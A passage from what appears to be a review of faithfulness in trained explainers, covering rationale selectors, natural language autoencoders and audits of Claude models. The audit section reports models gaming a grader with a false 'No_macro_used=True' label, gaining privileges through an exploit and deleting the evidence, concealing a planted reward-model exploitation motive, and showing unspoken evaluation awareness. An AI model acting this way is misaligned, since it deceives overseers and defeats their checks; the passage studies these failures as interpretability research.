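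With about 10% of the words selected, F1 was higher than the 2016 method's for beer appearance (59.9 against 56.2) and palate (50.9 against 47.5), but lower for aroma (40.1 against 57.3). Chang and colleagues suggest that the passages annotators marked for aroma often mix praise and criticism, so a selector that picks out only one of them misses much of the marked text. On Amazon reviews that list pros and cons, F1 was higher for both books (43.6 against 29.5) and electronics (46.4 against 31.3).

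The method can show the evidence for both verdicts. For one positive beer review, it selected a passage about the frothy head as support for "positive" and "really light body like water" as support for "negative". Showing both reduces the reader's exposure to one-sided selection, but the excerpts don't show how much weight each deserves.

### A shared encoder

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FR*, attribute the problem to the predictor learning faster than the selector and so memorising meaningless fragments early in training. They varied the learning rates in the 2016 method, and the selections matched the annotations best when the predictor's rate was about a fifth of the selector's.

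FR avoids this tuning by giving both networks the same encoder, the part that turns each word into a vector that reflects its context. One small layer on top of the encoder selects which words to show, and another predicts the label from those words. The encoder processes the full text first and then the selected words, so a change that helps only with the meaningless fragments may make selection worse.

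The paper also offers a proof that, at the optimum, FR's predictor gives the same output for all selections made up of uninformative words, but two of its steps don't follow. The first assumes that if adding a useless word leaves the prediction unchanged, the selection must be unchanged, but different selections can lead to the same prediction. The second infers that the encoder's vectors are unchanged because the selection is, but many different vectors can lead to the same selection. A sufficiently large encoder could also detect masked text by its blanks and process it differently from full text. Sharing the encoder may make a code harder to learn, but it doesn't prevent one.

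The experiments are better evidence. F1 rose from 72.3 to 82.8 for beer appearance, from 58.1 to 73.4 for aroma, and from 65.5 to 67.0 for palate. It rose by 7 to 11 points on three sets of hotel reviews. Liu and colleagues also planted a code before joint training by teaching the selector to show the first word of a review for one label and hide it for the other. They stopped when it did this correctly for a given share of reviews. The table shows the results after joint training on palate.

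| Planted code correct for | 2016 method: accuracy | 2016 method: F1 | FR: accuracy | FR: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62–63% of reviews | 87.2% | 43.9 | 84.0% | 59.6 |
| 66–67% | 83.9% | 42.7 | 81.5% | 63.4 |
| about 71% | 84.1% | 10.8 | 88.3% | 58.1 |
| about 76% | 87.6% | 8.8 | 84.8% | 51.0 |

With the strongest code, the 2016 method still predicted well, but its selections barely overlapped with the annotations. FR mostly recovered, though its F1 of 51.0 was well below the 67.0 it reached without a planted code. FR's predictor started with the selector's encoder, which had already learned something about sentiment, while the 2016 method's predictor started from random weights.

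FR also did better than the 2016 method in the interlocking test, where the predictor first trains only on opening sentences. After 20 rounds of that training on palate, FR's F1 was 52.9 and the 2016 method's was 0.6.

### Noise and attacks

A code depends on the predictor receiving exactly what the selector sent. In *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) replace some of the selected words with random ones during training. Words that are common across documents, such as "the" or a full stop, are the most likely to be replaced, while distinctive words usually stay. If the selector uses a full stop to mean "positive", the predictor will often receive another word instead, which makes the signal unreliable.

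This protects against only some codes. Replacing a word doesn't move it, so the predictor can still learn from the position of the selected word, as in the toy case. A code built from distinctive words, such as the names of colours, would also mostly survive.

Storek and colleagues tested the method with selectors based on BERT, a pretrained language model much larger than the networks in the earlier trials. They trained on 40,000 film reviews and tested on 2,000 others with marked rationales. They built this dataset because the beer reviews had been withdrawn at the request of the website they came from. The results are averages over five runs.

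| Selector | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | F1 without noise | F1 with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with fixed weights | 85.0% | 85.8% | 30.0 | 30.5 |
| BERT with trainable weights | 82.4% | 87.9% | 27.6 | 33.3 |

Without noise, the more flexible selector did worse on both measures, which fits the earlier claim that a selector can only create a code if it can work out the label by itself. However, its accuracy varied widely between runs (standard deviation of 8.6 points), so some of the improvement may come from more stable training.

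On questions about a passage, F1 rose from 19.3 to 23.8 and accuracy hardly changed. On a fact-checking task, F1 rose from 36.7 to 39.5, but accuracy fell from 82.1% to 78.2%. The best amount of noise differed between tasks, and too much lowered F1. The selector also sometimes learned to omit common words that belonged in the explanation, such as "film".

Liu and colleagues (2025) went further in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* and made their attacker, which looks for text that misleads the predictor, part of the training. Let $f_p$ be the predictor, $f_a$ the attacker, $Y_A$ a randomly chosen wrong label and *CE* the cross-entropy loss. The attacker minimises

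$$\mathrm{CE}\big(Y_A,\,f_p(f_a(X))\big)$$

and the predictor adds to its usual loss the term

$$\mathrm{CE}\big([\tfrac1n,\dots,\tfrac1n],\,f_p(f_a(X))\big)$$

which rewards it for giving all *n* labels equal probability when it receives the attacker's selection. The two updates alternate.

An obvious worry is that the attacker will select sincere praise from a negative review, and the predictor will then learn to ignore praise. Suppose the selector shows a phrase in a fraction *p* of positive reviews and the attacker shows it in a fraction *q* of negative ones. If the classes are equally common, the predictor's best forecast that a review with this phrase is positive is

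$$\frac{p+q/2}{p+q}$$

This is at least 0.75 whenever *q* is no larger than *p*, so praise that is more common in positive reviews still counts as evidence of a positive review. But the same arithmetic applies to a full stop. If both networks show it equally often, the forecast is 0.75, which still favours the correct class. The code then adds a loss of −ln 0.75, or 0.288 nats, per review, while a phrase that never occurs in the other class adds almost none. The remedy should therefore favour real evidence over the code without ruling the code out. The trained predictors were probably not in this state, because if they had been, attacks would have succeeded far more often than the observed rate of about 50%.

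The 2025 paper also compares several remedies on the same beer reviews. These are the F1 scores with about 10% of the words selected.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 method | 48.8 | 63.7 | 58.7 |
| Noise injection | 56.2 | 59.8 | 46.2 |
| FR | 50.8 | 64.2 | 60.2 |
| 2016 method with attacks | 57.8 | 66.6 | 62.0 |
| FR with attacks | 57.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 |

Adding attack training to the 2016 method improved F1 by 0.9 to 9.0 points across all nine beer-review settings (three aspects at three selection sizes). On hotel reviews, the gains were 4.6 points for location, 13.6 for service and 4.8 for cleanliness. On two graph datasets, the gains were 3.6 and 1.4 points, no larger than the spread between runs.

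The other remedies were less consistent. FR's advantage over the 2016 method was at most 2 points in this table, but with 20% of the words selected, its results ranged from 19.6 points better on aroma to 7.1 points worse on palate. Noise injection helped on only one aspect, perhaps because these networks were small and it had helped most with a large selector. All the text results come from a single random seed, so small differences between methods mean little.

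Performance is still poor with larger encoders. With BERT, FR's F1 for appearance was 26.4, and attack training raised it to 33.6. With the smaller networks, the two methods scored 50.8 and 57.7.

### A predictor that never trains on the selections

All of these remedies let the predictor learn from the selector's choices and then try to limit what it learns. REAL-X, the method from Jethani and colleagues, removes that source of learning. Each training step has three parts:

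1. For every example in a small batch, draw one mask by coin flips and another from the selector.
2. Adjust the predictor to give the right label a higher probability on the inputs with coin-flip masks.
3. Adjust the selector so that its own masks lead this predictor to the right label, minus a penalty for each visible feature.

In the last part, the predictor scores the selector's masks, but its weights don't change in response, so it can't learn that a visible first word means "negative".

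The table uses the three-bit example to compare this with the complement predictor. It gives the average log-probability of the label for three explanations, before any length penalty. The middle column is the gap that the complement predictor's term rewards.

| Features shown | Joint training | Gap between leftovers and selection | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c*, with *a* or *b* | −0.325 | 0.368 | −0.325 |
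| *a* or *b*, never *c* | −0.325 | 0.368 | −0.441 |
| *a* if the label is probably 1, otherwise nothing | −0.325 | 0 | −0.652 |

The complement predictor detects the pure code in the last row but not the omission of *c*. REAL-X gives both a lower score. As with EVAL-X, though, the explainer still scores better by leaving out *c* when the penalty is above 0.116 nats per feature.

On the synthetic datasets with a switch, REAL-X was at most about one percentage point less accurate than INVASE and selected more irrelevant features. But it found 93.5% to 98.4% of the relevant features, compared with 80.4% to 86.3% for INVASE.

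Jethani and colleagues warn that this separation is still needed when the explanation takes another form. For example, an explainer could output the weights of a simple linear model for each input. If those weights can adapt during training, they can encode the answer just as a mask can.

### Rewards for better descriptions

Verbalizers have no obvious counterpart to the coin-flip mask. The closest counterpart would be a reconstructor that never trains on the verbalizer's own text. But in Anthropic's autoencoders, about half of the variance explained came from training the verbalizer and reconstructor together.

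Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got garbled text in some early runs without a supervised warm start. A warm start keeps the text readable but doesn't make it true. Dingeto's verbalizers for template stories had one and still developed private codes.

Dingeto then tried to reward grounding directly, using the released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. One version trained the verbalizer on its own best-scoring descriptions, and another used reinforcement learning. Both raised the reward, which measured grounding clause by clause. Neither did better on the separate audit, which changes one claim at a time.

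| Fall in score required | Original | Trained on best descriptions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The figures are the share of specific claims that were grounded. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units the reward counted. A larger clause contains more information, so removing it hurts the reconstruction more, even if no single claim in it matters more than before.

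Choosing among finished descriptions did little better. When a judge that could check the facts picked the best of five, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%. The verbalizer rarely produced an accurate description for the judge to choose.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded true claims during training. Their autoencoder describes activations from Qwen3-8B. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, receives the text that produced the activation, four continuations sampled from the model, and a group of descriptions. It gives each description a score *s* from 1 to 9 for accuracy, and training adds

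$$0.0213\times\frac{s-5}{4}$$

to the reconstruction reward. They chose the constant so that the judge accounts for about half of the variation in the reward.

Penalising false claims throughout training reduced their number, but mainly by making the descriptions vague. One text concerned a Korean language programme that was handing out Cornell gift cards. The ordinary verbalizer wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola. The one trained with the penalty described an academic event or announcement, probably at a university, to do with Korean language or culture, which is safer but tells a reader much less.

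They had more success when they trained for 500 rounds without the judge and then for 50 with it. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and a rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The descriptions became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had injected into the model, but the other tests showed no clear decline. Timing may not be the only reason for the improvement, because in the short phase they also instructed the judge to give almost no credit for statements that were true but uninformative.

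The judge checks claims against the text, not against the activation. The explainer can therefore get a high score by correctly guessing what the text says, whether or not the activation contains that information. Claims about the model's inner state don't affect the score, because the judge can't check them. Auditors often care most about these claims, and a private code could persist in them.

Training for longer can also make descriptions less useful. In the same study, scores on every test improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became worse at naming the method behind a mathematical answer and at revealing when a passage was written, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that these details help reconstruction less than the details that gradually replace them.

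When the verbalizer received activations from 12 consecutive positions instead of one, it could take another shortcut by copying the text. Its longest word-for-word quotation averaged 11.2 tokens, up from 2.8. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. The verbalizer could therefore earn much of its score by copying, without describing how the model interprets the text. The other tests showed no sign that copying had done much harm yet.

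### Training the explained model

Dingeto argues for changing the model under study rather than the explainer. The simplest way would be to train the model to move its activations closer to their own reconstructions, but this made matters worse. A reconstruction loses some of the activation's content, so moving the activation towards it removes that content from the model. Newly trained classifiers could no longer recover previously readable facts, although the model predicted text as well as before.

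RECAP, which prevented private codes in the template stories, uses outside facts as its target instead. During training, small linear classifiers read the activation and predict chosen content, such as which words appeared recently. The model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta)+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}(h(\theta),y)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, φ for those of the classifiers, *h* for the activation and *y* for the facts to keep readable. The first term is the usual loss for predicting text, and *w* sets the weight of the second. In the template stories, this made the chosen facts fully readable and raised the loss for predicting text by only 0.001 nats. Verbalizers trained afterwards stated those facts correctly almost every time.

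The method worked less completely on Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. The table shows the downside of further training with RECAP and how well a new classifier could then tell whether a chosen word had appeared recently. "Balanced" means the training corrected for how rare each word is.

| Words kept readable | Increase in text loss (nats) | AUROC of a new classifier |
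|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64, balanced, smaller *w* | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512, balanced | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

The 0.010-nat drop in performance is too small to distinguish from zero with three runs. Without balancing, the run with 512 words failed. The built-in classifiers reached a low loss by always predicting "absent", and a test with a new classifier showed that nothing had become more readable. Training can therefore improve RECAP's own score without achieving RECAP's purpose.

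A verbalizer trained on the improved Pythia stated recent words correctly 44% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. But the share of claims that were grounded, meaning the reconstructor relied on them, still exceeded the share that were true by 0.33, down from 0.42, so at least a third of the claims were grounded but false. A classifier that reported as many of the words as the verbalizer was right about 80% of the time, so much of the readable content was missing from the verbalizer's text. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed this gap.

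Dingeto therefore recommends checking the verbalizer's claims with a separate classifier. On Pythia, such a classifier ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. In a harder test, a program replaced a true word in the description with whichever false word lowered the reconstruction score least. These replacements lowered the score about an eighth as much as random false words did. The classifier still detected them with an AUROC of 0.95, while the classifier for the ordinary model did no better than chance.

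This protection covers only the chosen words. For the next 64 most common words, which RECAP had not trained the model to keep readable, the classifier did no better than the one for the ordinary model. A developer must also choose what to protect before training and maintain that protection during any later training. When the model was trained further without the built-in classifiers, most of the gain was lost after 250 steps. Applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it.

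Content can also be readable without having much effect on the model. When Dingeto replaced the activation that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour changed by only about 0.003. A description of that content could be true, grounded and confirmed by a classifier without explaining why the model gave its answer.

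## Trained explainers in use: audits of Claude models

Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to audit Claude models before release, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The auditors want to know why a model behaved oddly or what it represented but didn't state, and they usually have no known answers to check the NLA's descriptions against.

In the routine Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, auditors run the verbalizer on the activations at many tokens of a transcript and read the descriptions to form a hypothesis about what caused the behaviour. They attend to themes more than details, because the details are often made up, and give more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens. They then test the hypothesis with another method. In a test on ordinary text, recurring claims were true more often, but the test covered only claims about the text.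 Neighbouring activations are also similar enough that a mistake could recur.

The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Auditors have to choose which parts of these transcripts to examine.

### Russian replies and a rigged calculator

Early training checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript with a Russian reply, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", the prompt's most obvious cue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They also counted language names in the descriptions for five transcripts, in each of which the model switched to a different language. Mentions of the eventual reply's language appeared well before the model wrote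 in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

This pattern made the researchers suspect the fine-tuning data. If someone had translated non-English prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, training would have rewarded the model for guessing a user's "real" language from faint cues. They later found such examples in the training data.

The faulty data are good evidence about where the habit came from, and the reconstruction score played no part in finding them. The counts are better evidence about the activations, because a verbalizer that was only guessing at foreign languages would have named the wrong ones too.

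In another test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that result instead of the tool's. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

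They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each recognisable component of a model's activations contributes to an output. A component for "ends with 91" was active on the original question, and the model attended to it more strongly than to the tool's result when it wrote the answer. This confirms the account of the calculation but doesn't test the conclusion about deception, which depends on where certain words appeared in the verbalizer's text.

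Some audit findings have less outside support. In one training task, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, but it used one and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* quotes descriptions such as "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and concludes that the model was deliberately deceiving a suspected grader. That may be right, but anyone who read the script could suspect it from the false label alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed up with a toy task in Opus 4.6, but an experiment on a different model and task can't confirm what Mythos Preview represented in this transcript.

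Bazzani and Mossing mention two further findings. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, descriptions referred to a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. In another investigation, an early version of Mythos Preview gained privileges through an exploit and then removed the evidence, and the descriptions called the removal an attempt to avoid detection. The transcript shows the removal, and the verbalizer adds a motive, which is the hardest part to check.

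### Signs of evaluation awareness

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better as a result. Models sometimes say in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but they could also suspect one without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this unspoken *evaluation awareness* in Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a grader read the description at each one. If any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test or benchmark, they counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

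They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. The awareness rate was above 5% on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those the model never said it suspected a test. Among 50 ordinary coding transcripts, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

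These percentages are useful for comparing conditions, but they don't measure how often the model believed it was in a test. They depend heavily on the rule that one flagged description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. A grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts with 50 tokens sampled from each, and about 39% with 500. The coding baseline is also imprecise, since two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation just above 5% is therefore hard to distinguish from ordinary coding.

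The comparisons between conditions are more convincing. The researchers steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness by adding a vector to its activations, and the measured rate rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were within the noise.

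### A model with a planted motive

In one kind of audit, the researchers did know the correct answer. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in *reward models*, the models that score answers during training. It was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and conceal why. An auditing agent, itself a language model, had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour.

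According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had an autoencoder, and in less than 3% when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all of the training data. It didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining data, since they found the invented study almost immediately. The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

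The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have produced the story about reward models from its own memory instead of finding it in the activation. A comparison between layers gives some evidence against this. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on activations from two-thirds of the way through the same model, its descriptions mentioned particular biases but not the idea of exploiting a reward model. If the story had come from memory alone, it should have appeared at both depths.

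But this sensitivity also makes the result harder to apply elsewhere. The successful autoencoder used a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research on the same model had located the relevant concept. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated on other Claude models use a layer about two-thirds of the way through. An auditor who didn't know the motive in advance could easily have chosen the layer where the autoencoder missed it.

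### What longer training changed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that as the reconstruction score increased with training, descriptions also became more informative on five tests with known answers. Some of the gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's increase from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat, and the quality of the writing fell steadily. The researchers take the flat rate as a sign that reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage false claims, but it also shows that the reward did little to discourage them. The fall in writing quality may be partly avoidable. In informal experiments, the researchers removed a logarithm from the reward formula and got much better writing at the same level of reconstruction, though training was slower.

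More training can also make an autoencoder worse at tasks that matter to an auditor. In Bazzani and Mossing's 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B, the scores for mathematical methods and historical periods fell after the first 100 of 500 rounds, although reconstruction kept improving. A developer who used the reconstruction score to decide when to stop would have trained too long for these tasks.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why the descriptions may lack useful information. One is that the activation doesn't contain it. This may explain the results of their test of misleading hints. Qwen saw 30 questions with a black square beside each correct option, then a final question with the square beside a wrong one. A judge read the description at the last square and estimated whether the hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer. The scores barely changed after the first 100 rounds, and none of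 the improved training recipes raised them.

Alternatively, the activation may contain the information, but mentioning it may not improve reconstruction enough. This would explain the decline on mathematical methods and historical periods. Finally, the reward may favour reporting the information, but the verbalizer may need more training to learn to do so. Scores for recovering a secret word, and for naming a concept the researchers had injected into the model, rose for most of training.

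Bazzani and Mossing have not tested these explanations against each other. For hints, Denamganaï's experiment points towards a weak incentive, because a linear classifier could partly detect from a single activation whether a hint had changed the answer, even though the descriptions never mentioned the hint. But that experiment used other models and a different position in the text, so each explanation could be right in its own setting.

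### Identifying a state without describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the reconstruction score is the wrong kind of evidence for much of what auditors want to know. A description that identifies an activation is enough to reconstruct it, even if the description is wrong about what the activation does in the model.

Their example is a description that lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and says the state's purpose is to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the purpose leaves the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false one, such as estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new wording moves the reconstructed vector. Altering the state and observing the model's output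 could distinguish between the two purposes.

They apply the same reasoning to evaluation awareness. The comparisons show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. That state could be a belief about being in a test, but a representation of an artificial prompt or a familiar benchmark format would respond to the same changes. Some of the published examples support this objection. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness, but a model could recognise a benchmark's format from its training data without concluding anything about its present situation.

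Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that a description needs confirmation, and they support their own cases with other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that such methods are least available where auditors most need them. Researchers can search training data to find out why a model replied in Russian, but they have no independent record of a model's hidden beliefs or of a motive that nobody planted.

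The argument is sound as a warning against treating a high score as proof. But Šekrst and Geld go too far when they conclude that the score is "completely insensitive" to claims about what a state does. They acknowledge elsewhere that such a claim can change the reconstruction. If an activation contains information about its own role, a true account of that role might produce a closer reconstruction on average than a false one. The score would then be weak evidence for the claim.

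### What steering adds

The steering experiments try to test a description by editing it and seeing how the model's output changes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's description at the line break mentions a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit references with references to a mouse and words that rhyme with "mouse". They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, though some of the outputs were odd. The most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

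Adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, without mentioning odd numbers, and the resulting vector produced more odd answers than a random vector did. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

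Šekrst and Geld say the edited vector may act much like an added instruction that even numbers are penalized. If so, the experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn an English phrase into an effective vector, but it shows less about whether the original description of the state as a belief about rewards was accurate.

An outside test shows why the choice of control matters. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) had open models answer mathematics problems without written reasoning. For one problem, the description suggested that Gemma was looking for a special kind of composite number, which would explain its wrong answer of 561. When they edited the description to state the right goal and steered Gemma with the difference between the two versions, its answer changed. They then made similar edits for 65 problems that seemed correctable.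 Steering with each problem's own vector corrected 11 answers, and steering with a vector from another problem, chosen at random, corrected 10. This suggests that most of the corrections came from disturbing the activation, not from what the edit said.

Hu and Greenblatt conclude that the descriptions "possibly, but definitely not reliably" reveal hidden reasoning. They could not rule out that the verbalizer infers the problem and the answer from the activation, then makes up plausible steps between them.

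### Compared with reading the transcript

An auditor also has the transcript, so a description is useful only if it adds information that the transcript lacks. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using behaviour that nobody had planted. Three of the four researchers had worked on Anthropic's autoencoder paper.

They collected surprising responses from open models and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called "randomNum" in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. A second language model, the predictor, then judged whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It used either the transcript alone or the transcript and up to five calls to an autoencoder, each covering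 up to 32 tokens. The table gives the predictor's AUROC on 1,294 such edits.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Transcript and autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.654 |

The autoencoder did not help any of the predictors, and it made Gemini's predictions much worse. Two other tools that read activations did not help either. Changing the number of calls or tokens made no real difference.

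The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. A judge found an explicit statement of the cause for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. The descriptions also made Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not.

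In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals and chose the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of another tool. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. When given only the transcript, the predictor had correctly identified where the name came from.

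Karvonen and colleagues also examined the claim that autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses. They described the behaviours in the published case studies to two older Claude models, left out the causes, and asked for five guesses at each cause. For the foreign-language replies, Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data as its first guess in 9 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 included it in its first three guesses in 6 of 10. For the calculator, both models gave the right cause first every time. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made the task easier. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one is right, and the autoencoder may have helped the auditors choose.

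In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues point out that the behaviour in Anthropic's audits is often more sophisticated than in this test, and that auditors often want to know what a model believed rather than what would have changed its answer. But claims about belief often imply a cause. If a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy", this is reassuring only if the model would not have gone ahead if it had considered the bypass illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive evidence, and add that most of Anthropic's published case studies have no comparison with a reader who had only the transcript.

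How useful an explainer's descriptions are can depend on which model reads them. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's age group, native language or historical period. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read the autoencoder's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions are less useful to an auditor who can use a strong model as the reader.

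There is also good evidence that verbalizers can find information that the text doesn't contain. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared models that others had trained to conceal different secret words. The models all processed the same text, which contained none of those words. A model's own secret appeared in the descriptions at 12% to 25% of positions, and another model's secret at no more than 2.8%. A verbalizer that relied only on the text would have given the same answer for every model. A secret word that a model has learned to hint at throughout a conversation is probably easier to find than the reason for a single decision.

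### Misses that nobody counts

The published audits are cases where the descriptions led to a finding. When auditors find nothing unusual, they usually can't tell whether there was nothing to find or the verbalizer left something out. Case studies can therefore show that the method sometimes works, but not how often.

Audits that use an autoencoder often miss answers that researchers already know. In the audit with a planted motive, at least 85% of the attempts made without access to the training data failed, even with an autoencoder. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model's output stated a suspicion of being tested more often than the autoencoder detected one. Even the autoencoder's descriptions of tokens next to these statements did not mention the suspicion.

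Reading only a sample of the descriptions causes further misses. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions, one for every position in transcripts from four datasets. On three of the datasets, between 1.3% and 30% of the descriptions referred to the threat an auditor would be looking for. If 1.3% of the descriptions in a transcript refer to the threat, an auditor who reads 50 at random will see none of those about half the time.

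Choosing positions more carefully can help. On those three datasets, descriptions of 5% of the positions gave nearly the same success rate as descriptions of all of them. The method that usually chose best uses the structure of the chat. But it was trained on descriptions already labelled for the threat in question, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem doesn't have.

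## What this implies for training language models to explain themselves

Developers can train a language model to explain its own answers instead of training a separate verbalizer. The usual score is *simulatability*, or how well a reader with the explanation predicts the model's answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats this as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model judge rather than any black box. The reader normally has the whole input too, so the explanation only has to supply what the reader can't infer from the input.

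### Explanations that give away the answer

A model can get a high score by restating its answer. "I chose B because B is right" lets any reader predict B, but gives no reason for the choice. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this *label leakage* and propose a score that corrects for it. For each case, they check whether the reader predicts the model's answer *ŷ* from the input *x* and the explanation *e* together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. A case leaks if the explanation alone is enough. They then compute the average gain separately for leaking cases (*k* = 1) and the rest (*k* = 0), and give the two groups equal weight:

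$$\mathrm{LAS}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i,e_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\big),\qquad \mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac12(\mathrm{LAS}_0+\mathrm{LAS}_1)$$

The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the reader predicts correctly and 0 otherwise, and $n_k$ is the number of cases in the group. Suppose a reader makes these predictions for 100 cases:

| | Cases | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change |
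|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60% | 95% | +35 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 60% | 55% | −5 |

The raw gain is 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 5 = 27 percentage points. The adjusted gain weights the two groups equally, so it is only (35 − 5)/2 = 15 points. Explanations that don't give away the answer make the reader slightly worse at predicting, but this drop is a single case, from 12 correct predictions to 11. That one case lowers the adjusted score by 2.5 points, so the adjusted score is noisy when nearly all explanations leak.

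Explanations that leak the answer can still be good, since a good reason often implies its conclusion. When Hase and colleagues used T5, a pretrained language model, as the reader, human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time for common-sense questions and about 97% of the time for a task about how two sentences are logically related. But leakage can hide a serious fault. One model's explanations let the reader predict 93.7% of its answers about sentence pairs, yet its adjusted score was −15.8 because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead. Crowd workers' ratings would not have exposed this, because leaking the answer was the strongest predictor of a high rating, and ratings had little relation to the adjusted score.

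Hase and colleagues also trained the explainer and the reader together, much like a selector and its predictor. The explainer's added loss was

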